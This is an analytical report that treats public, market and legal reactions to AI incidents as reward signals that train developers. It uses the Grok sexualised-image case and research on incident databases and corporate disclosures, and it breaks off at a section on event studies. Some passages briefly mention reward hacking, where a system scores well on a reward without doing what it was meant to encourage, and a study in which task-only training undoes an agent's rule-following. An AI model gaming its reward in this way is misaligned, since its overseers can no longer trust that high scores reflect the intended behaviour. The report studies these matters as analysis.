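# Reinforcement learning as a model of how reactions to incidents change AI developers and AI systems

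## What the comparison claims, and the reinforcement learning it relies on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. Its vocabulary also seems to fit what happens when an AI system causes harm, other people respond, and the organisation that built the system, as often happens, behaves differently afterwards. The comparison treats the response as the score and the organisation as the learner.

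In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A reaction is what the press, the public, users, investors, courts or governments do in response. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use.

A recent case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs inside his social network X. In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for altering images. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that users found they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, and that millions of sexualised images of adults and minors followed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Musk at first laughed at the pictures and praised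 the jump in X's user numbers.

Authorities reacted within weeks. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 (Taylor Wessing, 2026). California's attorney general opened another, and several countries blocked Grok or began inquiries (The Express Tribune, 2026). On 14 January xAI announced "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which by then owned xAI. An EU ban on AI systems that produce such images took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

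In this comparison, Musk's companies acted by releasing an image editor whose safeguards failed to stop these requests. The first reward, more users, was positive. Later rewards were negative, and the companies restricted the feature. The claim is that reactions to incidents train developers in roughly the way that rewards train a model. Whatever came before a bad outcome becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on how bad the outcome was and how bad the developer expected it to be. This claim is much stronger than the familiar observation that companies respond to criticism, and it could be wrong.

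### The loop

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, explain reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. The app plays a video, the user watches it to the end or swipes it away, and the app picks another. The state is the situation at the moment of choice, here the record of what this user has watched and skipped. The action is the choice of the next video. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is the number that scores the action's outcome, here watch-time, though in general a reward can be negative. The learning algorithm then changes the policy, a step called the update, and the loop starts again from a new state.

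A reward evaluates an action without identifying a better one. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019), a retrospective by one of the field's founders, contrasts this with supervised learning, where each training example is labeled with the correct output. Barto's analogy is a film critic who rates films fresh or rotten without knowing how they could have been better. The critic doesn't even need to see a film and could judge it by its effect on other viewers. Much of the public reaction to AI incidents is like this. A newspaper reader disgusted by Grok's images usually has no view on which safeguard was missing and can't observe the decisions inside xAI that left it out.

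Because the reward does not identify the right action, the learner has to find it by exploration, which means trying actions whose results are still unknown. An app that showed a user only their favourite topic would never learn which other topics they might like. Barto likens the process to natural selection because both need a variety of alternatives to select from. From outside, the conduct of Musk's companies in 2026 looks a little like this. They first limited image generation, then blocked certain edits of real people, then used geoblocking (switching a function off by the user's location) where local law forbids such pictures, and in July xAI sued a user. This sequence does not show whether anyone there was experimenting or merely making concessions one step at a time.

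Reinforcement learning discounts rewards, giving them less weight the later they arrive. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual method, a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9 per month, a penalty of −4 that comes eleven months after the decision counts as −4 × 0.9^11, or about −1.26. Eleven months is roughly the gap between Grok's image feature and the Oregon and Virginia lawsuits.

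How far ahead a learner looks can greatly change its behaviour. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign because its planning horizon is too short. An engineer sets the discount factor γ in software, but nobody sets it for a company, so an observer would have to infer it from how the company trades present gains against later losses.

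### The update rule and a worked example

Many methods turn rewards into updates. The simplest one that works directly on the policy is a policy-gradient rule known as REINFORCE. The policy depends on an adjustable number θ (theta). A large language model has billions of such numbers, but one is enough to see how the rule works. After each action, θ changes by

Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one reward moves the policy, r is the reward, and b is the baseline, the reward that the learner expected. The probability that the policy gave to action a in state s is π(a | s). The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) measures how steeply the logarithm of that probability changes with θ, and so gives the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of p divided by p, so using the logarithm gives an action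 that the policy takes often a smaller push each time, which offsets the larger number of pushes.

Only the difference r − b changes the policy. Developers train current language models on the same principle. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) have a model write a group of answers to one prompt, reward each answer, and subtract the group's average from each answer's reward before updating the model. This makes a decent answer less likely if the other answers in its group are excellent.

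Now suppose that a developer with a finished model can either release it now or test it longer. Let the probability of "release now" follow the logistic function p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), so that θ = 0 gives each choice a probability of 0.5. The developer releases. An incident follows, and the fines, lost customers and bad press add up to a reward of −4, where the developer had expected +1. (The units are arbitrary.) For a logistic policy the gradient of log p is 1 − p, which here is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5,

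Δθ = 0.5 × (−4 − 1) × 0.5 = −1.25

and the new probability of "release now" is 1 / (1 + e^1.25), or about 0.22. One bad outcome has cut it from one in two to a little over one in five. With a learning rate of 0.1 the same outcome would have cut it only to 0.44.

The same arithmetic produces quite different lessons when the inputs change. Every row below starts from θ = 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.5.

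| What happens | Reward | Baseline | Change in θ | Probability of "release now" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, incident, mild reaction | −2 | +1 | −0.75 | 0.32 |
| Release, incident, strong reaction | −4 | +1 | −1.25 | 0.22 |
| Release, incident, very strong reaction | −8 | +1 | −2.25 | 0.10 |
| Release, incident, strong reaction eleven months late (γ = 0.9 per month) | −1.26 | +1 | −0.56 | 0.36 |
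| Release, incident, strong reaction that the developer expected | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Release, incident, no reaction, many new users | +3 | +1 | +0.50 | 0.62 |
| Test longer, lose customers to a rival | −1 | +1 | +0.50 | 0.62 |

The sixth row is uncomfortable because the rule includes only reward, not harm. If an incident hurts many people but draws no reaction while the product gains users, the decision that led to it becomes more likely. The last row ends at the same probability without any incident, because a developer that loses business through caution learns to be less cautious.

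The row with the expected penalty describes a company that has already taken the fine into account. SpaceX may be an example. According to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros in the filing for its stock-market listing. A company that has disclosed such a figure will be less surprised by a judgment of that size, although a risk disclosure is not a forecast.

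A developer who expects a penalty can still learn by trying the alternative. Suppose the developer who expects −4 tests longer and receives +1. The difference from the baseline is then +5 in favour of testing, and θ moves by −1.25, the same amount as the unexpected penalty moved it. Over many trials, the baseline cancels out of the average update and only makes the updates vary less. But developers do not go through many major incidents, so what they learn depends heavily on what they expected when a particular penalty arrived and on whether they ever try the alternative.

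### Three learners

The "system" in "the system learned from the scandal" could be a company, a parliament or a neural network, and the comparison fits each to a different degree. The table shows what plays each part.

| Learner | Actions | Policy | Reward | Update | Literal or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release, delay, restrict or withdraw a system | The habits and procedures that make some decisions likelier than others | Users, revenue, share price, press coverage, fines, lawsuits | New procedures, safeguards or staffing, and a changed readiness to release | Comparison. Nobody adds these things up into one number |
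| Government | Pass a law, enforce an existing one, or leave things alone | The readiness of lawmakers and regulators to do each of these | Votes, approval, press coverage, pressure from companies and other governments | A changed readiness to legislate or enforce | Comparison, and a looser one, because the rewards are harder to observe |
| Model | Produce a word or a whole answer | The probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations of a text | A score from human ratings, from a second model that imitates them, or from an automatic check | A change to the model's parameters | Literal, but only while the developer trains the model by reinforcement learning |

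The model's row is literal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert and colleagues describe it, many hired workers compare pairs of texts and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model on those choices to rate any text, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce text that the reward model rates highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the technique in the same terms, with human evaluations or preferences serving "as a reward signal".

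A lawsuit is not a reward in this sense, because it changes a model's parameters only if the developer turns the complaint into ratings or tests and then trains the model on them. A developer can also learn from an incident and respond without changing the model's parameters, for example by geoblocking, which restricts access based on the user's location.

For the developer, the remaining terms have rough counterparts. The state is the company's situation when it decides, including what the law forbids, what its rivals have just launched and how much money it has left. The baseline is the result its managers expected. The learning rate is how much the company reorganises after a single incident, which outsiders can sometimes see. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A change in that number after January 2026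 would count as an update and would be better evidence than a press statement.

What the company changes also depends on which earlier decision it blames for the outcome. Researchers call the problem of identifying that decision credit assignment. In its reply to the Oregon and Virginia suits, the company wrote that people had made the images by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working around its safeguards. The attorneys general of both states say the company chose weak safeguards for profit. If the company believes its own reply, it will change how it treats users, for instance by suing some of them, and will have little reason to change how it releases products.

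In the comparison, a new law is an action the government takes as a learner, and it also changes the rewards that developers face from then on. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the ban forbids providers to place an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. Liu and colleagues call societal regulations "structurally similar to reward functions" because both specify measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions while leaving part of the intention unstated. The unstated part leaves room for reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

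However, a legal penalty doesn't change the reward r in the update rule if the regulator never imposes it. The Digital Services Act already required very large platforms in the EU to identify and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the act mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation of X is still unresolved, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has.

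### Where the idea comes from

The comparison returns reinforcement learning to its origins, since the field borrowed its central idea from the study of animals. Lambert and colleagues trace the word "reward" to the law of effect and to research on operant conditioning, the process by which the consequences of an action make an animal more or less likely to repeat it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect in 1911, in a passage that Barto reprints. Under this law, a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation, and more likely to recur in it, when satisfaction closely follows, and less likely to recur when discomfort does. Thorndike added that a stronger pleasure or pain changes the connection more. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a similar machine, in which a pain stimulus cancelled tentative choices and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent.

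People applied the law of effect to society long before anyone programmed it into a computer. In *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, Postman (1947) observed that businessmen, lawmakers, parents and educators had always acted on the belief that rewards and punishments select behaviour, while psychologists still disagreed about whether the law was true. They have not fully settled the question. Barto calls the law controversial in animal learning theory and mentions that psychologists have modified it, partly because reward and punishment differ in their effects. This difference is a problem for the comparison because most reactions to AI incidents are punishments, and the update rule makes equal and opposite changes for a shortfall of 5 and a surplus of 5.

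Thorndike's law covers one animal in one situation. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most closely associated with operant conditioning, applied the pattern much more broadly in *Selection by Consequences* (1981). He held that selection by consequences shapes the evolution of species, the behaviour of individuals, and the evolution of cultures. He wrote that the process occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things", so it could apply to both an AI developer and its model.

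The new abstract for the journal reprint of *Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984) attributes the evolution of a culture to the effect on the group, not to the consequences that reinforce individual members. This qualification matters for companies because a company pays the fine, while the manager who chose the release date may have collected a bonus and left. Anyone who calls the company a learner therefore needs to explain how the penalty affects the people who make its decisions.

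Research on organisations supplies part of that account. In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March proposed that a firm aims for a satisfactory result rather than the best possible one. The result it counts as satisfactory is its aspiration level, which draws on the firm's own past results, the results of comparable firms, and its earlier aspirations, according to the overview *Performance Feedback Theory*. Results below that level lead the firm to search for alternative strategies, and results above it strengthen the current one. This is very nearly r − b, with the aspiration level as the baseline. Unlike the update rule alone, it implies that if firms take part of their baseline from their rivals, a scandal that hits the whole industry lowers every firm's baseline, and each firm learns less from its own share of the scandal.

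Cyert and March's theory does not match the update rule exactly, because a bad result prompts the firm to search for solutions instead of making one particular action less likely. This is closer to a rise in exploration, and the search may lead anywhere. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen et al., 2025) adds that firms also compare their performance with a second reference point, the level they need to survive. A young company near that level may respond to a penalty quite differently from a rich one. The University of Zurich's *New article in Academy of Management Review by Prof Keil* points to another account of how firms use feedback, besides the aspiration model. It is rooted in March's later work and concentrates on the alternatives available to the firm and how hard they are to evaluate.

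Of the works that discuss reinforcement learning itself, the 2022 white paper by Gilbert and colleagues comes closest to stating the comparison. It distinguishes three kinds of feedback, all of which appear in a heating system. In control feedback, an ordinary thermostat turns the furnace on and off by a fixed rule. In behavioural feedback, a smart thermostat changes the rule itself after checking how steady it kept the temperature. Exogenous feedback begins when smart thermostats in many homes change people's idea of a comfortable home and the load on the electricity grid.

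Gilbert and colleagues also write that practitioners use reinforcement learning as a "metaphor", and that one can view a company's strategic use of machine learning as "human-driven RL", with engineers in place of the algorithm. This comes close to describing the developer as the learner. But the reward they mostly have in mind is a business measure such as watch-time, and the exogenous feedback they describe is drift in the environment. The comparison also requires the environment's response to harm to reach the company as a reward.

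Two later papers, both from 2025, cover other parts of the comparison. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* treats developers, deployers and users as agents who adapt to rules and markets, and allows that one high-profile failure "may trigger regulatory cascades". This is much the same process, but the paper includes no reward or update rule. *Media and responsible AI governance* presents a game-theoretic model with four kinds of player: users, developers, regulators, and a "commentariat" that can investigate either developers or regulators. Regulators who do their job bear a cost, gain a benefit when they catch an unsafe developer, and punish that developer. The model includes the right participants and an explicit punishment, but it uses the mathematics of game theory rather than reinforcement learning.

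The most recent related model treats the AI agents themselves as the learners. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that must choose between completing its task and respecting a rule of conduct. The agent tracks how often its surroundings reward each choice in each situation, and with enough experience its choices come to match those frequencies. They call this process socialization when humans supply the rewards, and they show that later training that rewards only the task can undo it.

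Thorndike, Cyert and March each supply a component of the comparison, Skinner describes a general pattern that would cover this case, and Gilbert and colleagues contribute the idea of a company as a reinforcement learner. None of them both describes and tests the whole chain, in which an incident causes a reaction and the reaction changes the developer.

### What the comparison has to predict

Describing a scandal in terms of rewards is informative only if it rules out some outcomes, since anyone can describe a scandal that way after the fact.

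The simplest prediction is that penalised behaviour becomes rarer. Testing this requires naming the behaviour beforehand and counting how often it occurs, because a company under pressure always changes something. Grok shows why announcements are not enough evidence. Taylor Wessing notes that on the morning after the January announcement, there were reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. In June, Clubic relayed a Wired investigation that found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website. That finding is compatible with a large fall from the millions of images in January, and the learning rule never reduces a probability to zero. But the number of images still accessible does not measure how many new ones Grok was producing.

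A fair test also needs developers who suffered no penalty, because the simple rule changes a learner only through rewards it receives itself. If xAI's rivals tightened their image tools just as much after watching what happened to xAI, their changes came from imitation or foresight.

Larger and quicker penalties should also change behaviour more than small and late ones. In the worked example, doubling the penalty from −4 to −8 lowered the probability of "release now" from 0.22 to 0.10, while a delay of eleven months left it at 0.36. The exact figures don't apply to real companies, but the ordering should hold after allowing for what each company expected. This is hard to test because heavy penalties tend to follow serious harms, and a developer's staff may respond to how serious the harm was. Evidence for the prediction has to come from penalties that differ for reasons unrelated to the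 harm, as when similar conduct leads to a lawsuit in one state but not in another.

The most distinctive prediction is that harmful behaviour should persist when the developer isn't punished for it, spread if it is rewarded, and return once penalties stop. Suppose the developer whose probability of "release now" fell to 0.22 releases twice more, draws no reaction, and earns +3 each time against the old baseline of +1. The first release raises the probability to 0.38 and the second to 0.54, slightly above its level before the incident. If developers repair unpublicized harms as readily as publicized ones, or stay careful for years after the last penalty, then reward does not govern their conduct.

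## Which incidents draw a reaction, and which harms ever cost the developer anything

A developer can learn only from penalties it receives. With Grok's image editor, the public could easily see what was wrong with the pictures and knew whose product had made them. Most harms are harder to see and harder to pin on a company. Before a harm lowers a developer's reward, someone has to notice it and report it, and the report has to reach an audience that knows which company built or ran the system. Someone also has to be able to penalize the company. If any of these steps fails, the harmful decision gets the same update as a harmless one.

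### Noticing and reporting

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a harm to an entry in a public database as a funnel with six stages. The harm has to be detectable. Somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who will report it. The people or software running the database must then pick up the report and judge that it fits their definition of an incident. The losses multiply, so if half the harms reaching each stage got through it (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real ones), one in 64 would reach the database.

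Mengesha and colleagues expect the harms that draw a reaction to be sudden, dramatic and new, with articulate English-speaking victims, as when an American chatbot writes something shocking and the exchange goes viral. Their example of a harm that probably won't draw a reaction is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. None of those people can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

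They also estimate how much of one kind of harm goes unrecorded: conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when an American user sought support. No company publishes that number, so they calculated it from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI's test results on how often its models handled such conversations badly, and estimates of total chatbot use. The result was about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, contained six matching cases of individual people for 2025.

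These numbers measure different things. Most of the 4 million conversations presumably led to no injury, and the estimate assumes that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. But if even one in ten thousand of those conversations contributed to serious harm, that would be 400 cases.

The same estimate shows another problem with the reward. Conversations of this kind roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%, but the number that went badly rose. Because newspapers report on victims rather than rates, a developer whose chatbot has become safer per conversation can face a worse reaction than before if more people use it.

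Slow harms are especially hard to catch at this stage because there may be no event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional disturbance as examples. Every case in its records came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none includes a child's own account.

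Developers are often the first to learn of a harm because they receive the complaints and bug reports. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why they seldom share what they learn. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years later they mostly have not. A written account of a harm and its causes would help a plaintiff's lawyer, and a court can order a company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. The prospect of a penalty thus discourages even an honest company from writing down the information it would need to learn from the harm. A few places legally require incident reporting, but these rules cover only a small part of the field.

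### Attention, and what the databases measure

Almost all the systematic evidence on AI incidents comes from three public databases. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The AIAAIC Repository (for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also selects cases by hand. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. All three depend mainly on the news, so their contents reflect what journalists found interesting as well as what went wrong.

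The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor also count incidents differently. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the first listed 1,460 incidents and the second 9,218. The OECD's software groups articles published within a four-day window, so a later follow-up story can become a separate incident. For the question about chatbots and self-harm, the monitor returned 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the trend. Depending on how much coverage it gets, an event can therefore appear many times or not at all.

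Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, decided against using the number of articles attached to an incident to measure how much attention it received. They found that a single prolific contributor often collects most of the articles about an incident. One such contributor told them that the search ends when new articles stop adding anything, or when time runs out.

Attention also changes over time for reasons unrelated to harm. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, growing public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger problem. If so, a failure that would have been a scandal in 2023 may now bring its developer no penalty, even though it harms the victim just as much.

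### Tying the harm to a company

Richards and colleagues studied what happened after incidents became public, using all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and their 4,743 attached reports. Since 2023 the database's editors had been tagging reports that contained a "response", which they defined as an official public acknowledgement from the organisation allegedly responsible. The tag appeared on 163 reports from 48 incidents, or 5% of the incidents.

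Even this small figure is an overestimate, because only 5 of the 163 reports fitted the editors' definition. One concerned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. A Microsoft vice president then published a blog post about learning from the incident. In other reports, a spokesperson had answered a journalist's questions, often by blaming a customer or a supplier. Many of the rest described actions by victims, parents, police and legislators, which count as reactions in the sense used here.

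Richards and colleagues found no sign that incidents are more likely to draw a response when it is clear who was responsible. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of incidents with a response. These shares imply that an incident with no known developer or deployer was about four times as likely to have a tagged response as one where a single known organisation had filled both roles.

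Most of the incidents with nobody to blame involved deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos faked with AI. In 2023, fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organised, the police investigated, the state committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. In reinforcement learning terms, the learner was a government, because the strong reaction reached legislators but not the developer of the image tool, whom nobody had identified. Richards and colleagues add that the public debate about deepfakes focused on the people who made and shared them, and left out how anonymous sharing on social media had hidden who they were.

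Part of the fourfold difference probably comes from how editors tagged reactions. When nobody knew the developer, an editor could tag only other people's reactions, but when the developer was known, the official definition pointed towards company statements. With only 48 incidents, the difference is weak evidence that anonymity increases outcry, but better evidence that being able to identify the developer does not by itself bring accountability.

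The paper looks at three things that seemed to make a substantive response more or less likely.

Richards and colleagues found no response from large technology companies when their language models failed in products deployed by other businesses. The companies did respond to similar failures in chatbots they ran themselves, such as Tay and Google's Gemini. Selling a model through other businesses may therefore weaken the link between a developer and the harm its model does.

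**Who was harmed.** In seven of the incidents that drew a response, one organisation had built and run the system, and its users were harmed. Public authorities held the organisation to account in three of these, for instance under existing trade or data law. The other four led mostly to statements or a temporarily disabled feature. By contrast, Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month when it harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases.

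The three incidents with by far the most tagged responses had all caused public controversy, but this is nearly circular because the tags themselves recorded much of that controversy. Comparing similar incidents is more informative. The database contained 41 Tesla crashes in which users suffered harm. Journalists and others have often blamed the driver for this kind of accident, but when Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists criticized the company. The seriousness of the harm did not by itself determine the reaction. Wrongful arrests involving police face recognition or ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, drew almost no response, although one man spent nearly a year in jail.

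### From blame to cost

The cost of an incident to a company is the hardest thing to observe, because companies rarely publish it. Securities filings provide indirect evidence. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. If a kind of harm had become expensive enough to matter to investors, it should appear in these filings.

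*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,001 incidents from the three databases, dated between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk, and the researchers checked samples against a human's labels. For each incident, they checked whether the company had already named that type of risk in its filings when the incident began, and whether it then named the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the incident.

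| Category | Named before the incident? | Named afterwards? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, already warned of harmful content, so the incident counts as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention this kind of risk before or after the incident, so it counts as missed.

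Disclosure depended heavily on the type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctions, makes errors or comes under attack, but for only 2% (4 of 169) of social system harms, which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. A company that lists many risks will cover some incidents by chance, so Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, companies would have disclosed the relevant risk in their filings beforehand for 29% of social system harms, but they actually did so for 1%.

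Filings seldom changed in response to an incident. About 1% of incidents (23) led to a revision that mentioned the specific technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported under 2% of incidents (33).

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that a harm enters the filings mainly when someone can turn it into a cost for the company. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain, claim compensation or stop using the product, whereas disinformation harms the public and rarely gives any one person a claim. The wording of the filings fits this account. Of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, 245 had relevant passages that described harm only to the company.

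Fraud is a useful test because its victims are identifiable but often can't make the company pay. When criminals use a deepfake to advertise a scam on Facebook, the victim loses the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies had left the risk undisclosed in 42% of fraud incidents. Of the fraud incidents whose risk type had not been disclosed beforehand, 25% led to later disclosure, compared with 9% overall. The researchers take this to mean that companies disclose a risk once they come under pressure.

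This interpretation is plausible, but the data do not establish it. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they observed disclosures, not costs, so a missed incident may have cost the company nothing, or something it did not disclose. The size of the cost also matters. In 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital, and Amazon's filings named no AI harm before or after. The accident surely cost Amazon something, but probably too little for investors to care about.

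General wording is another weakness. In a sample of covered incidents, nearly half the matches relied on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Once added, such a sentence can cover every later incident of the types it lists. That may be why the share of missed incidents involving discriminatory or toxic content that affected groups or society fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. The cost of such incidents is unlikely to have changed so abruptly. Companies began naming AI risks in large numbers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and when a company first named a type of risk, it had had an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. In the terms of the update rule, the filings may reflect the baseline, the losses a company expects from AI in general, more than the reward for any one decision.

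The size of the gap also depends on the number of risk categories. With 7 broad groups instead of 24 types, companies missed 58% of social system harms and 33% of system failures, a much smaller gap than 98% against 33%.

The study's most important omission is private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, and TikTok, Anthropic and X came next. None of these four private companies is in the matched sample. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company. Allmendinger and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on news coverage, used language models as coders, and matched leniently by type of risk.

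Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, come closer to measuring actual costs by searching company filings for the incidents themselves. They began with 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database. Of these, 398 named no identifiable organisation, only an individual or a generic actor such as "scammers". Others involved private or foreign companies, or names that the researchers could not match with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies. In the following year, the companies' filings specifically described 4 of them and mentioned a legal consequence of 3 more.

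Those seven cases mostly involved large losses or formal legal action. They include the property company Zillow, which reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, where the impact was about $478 million. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to appear than limited ones (2 of 42 against 4 of 215). But the test had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting even a threefold difference, so it can't show that severity is irrelevant.

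### Whether news-based databases exaggerate the pattern

A sceptic could object that this selectivity comes largely from the databases. If a company quietly fixes a fault, compensates a customer or retrains a model, news outlets may not report it, and researchers would then wrongly record the incident as having had no consequences.

Good evidence supports part of this objection. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for responses in 9,705 entries from the same three databases, with one news article per entry. They found at least one response in 6,902 entries, or 71%, whereas Richards and colleagues found a tagged response in 5% of incidents. Almost all of the difference must come from how they defined a response. Popchanovska and colleagues counted steps by anyone, including lawsuits, official investigations, apologies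 and denials, and did not check whether anyone had carried out what the article reported. Their figure shows that complete silence is less common than the 48 tagged incidents suggest, but not that 71% of incidents left a developer worse off.

They also point out that much of the work after an incident happens inside companies, where engineers retrain models and change their monitoring without telling anyone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) raises the related problem that outsiders can't hold a developer accountable using internal records they can't see. Engineers who repair faults that no outsider has noticed are not responding to a public reaction. If such repairs were extensive, they would weaken the claim that reactions govern what developers do, but they would not show that reactions are less selective than they appear.

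The bias at the earlier steps is probably in the opposite direction. Harms missing from the databases are mostly ones that nobody recognised or reported, and developers are least likely to have been penalised for these. A complete list of harms would therefore probably include a larger share that led to no penalty. News coverage also cannot easily explain the gap that Allmendinger and colleagues found between system failures and social system harms, since both groups consist of incidents that had already made the news.

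### What this does to the reward

The reward therefore measures the developer's exposure, meaning what the harm is likely to cost the developer, and not the harm itself. The worked example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. There, releasing a product earned +3 if nobody reacted and −4 after a strong reaction, while testing longer could earn +1. Suppose now that every release does harm, and let q be the probability that the harm gets through all the steps and brings the penalty. The average reward for releasing is

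3 × (1 − q) − 4 × q = 3 − 7q

This falls below +1 only if q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A developer that harmed people with every release but was penalized for only one in four would, on average, learn to release more readily.

The probability q also differs between harms. If a crash with a named victim brings the penalty half the time, the average reward for a release that risks it is −0.5, and the developer becomes more careful. If damage to public information brings the penalty 2% of the time, the average reward is 2.86, and the developer becomes less careful, however many people the damage affects. At that probability, the penalty would have to be worse than −97, rather than −4, to make the release less attractive than testing.

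These numbers are invented, and they leave out anything developers do because their staff care about the harm. But with them, the comparison predicts more specifically that developers will improve fastest on harms where an identifiable victim has a claim against a known company, and slowest on harms spread across the public, even where the public harm is larger.

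## How markets, publicity and lawsuits change developers

Once someone traces a harm to a company, investors may sell its shares, journalists and researchers may criticise it by name, and victims or regulators may sue. If the comparison with reinforcement learning holds, the company should then change its behaviour, and change it more after a heavier penalty. Testing this requires measuring both the penalty and the change. Researchers have mostly used share prices to measure the penalty.

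### Measuring the penalty from share prices

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement came from one piece of news. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, applied the method to 776 news reports of cyberattacks on US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. For each company they took 250 trading days, ending 50 days before the report, and worked out how its shares normally moved with the whole market and with two other regular patterns (small companies against large ones, and cheap shares against expensive ones). From this they calculated the return to expect on the day of the report. The abnormal return is the remainder:

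abnormal return = actual return − expected return

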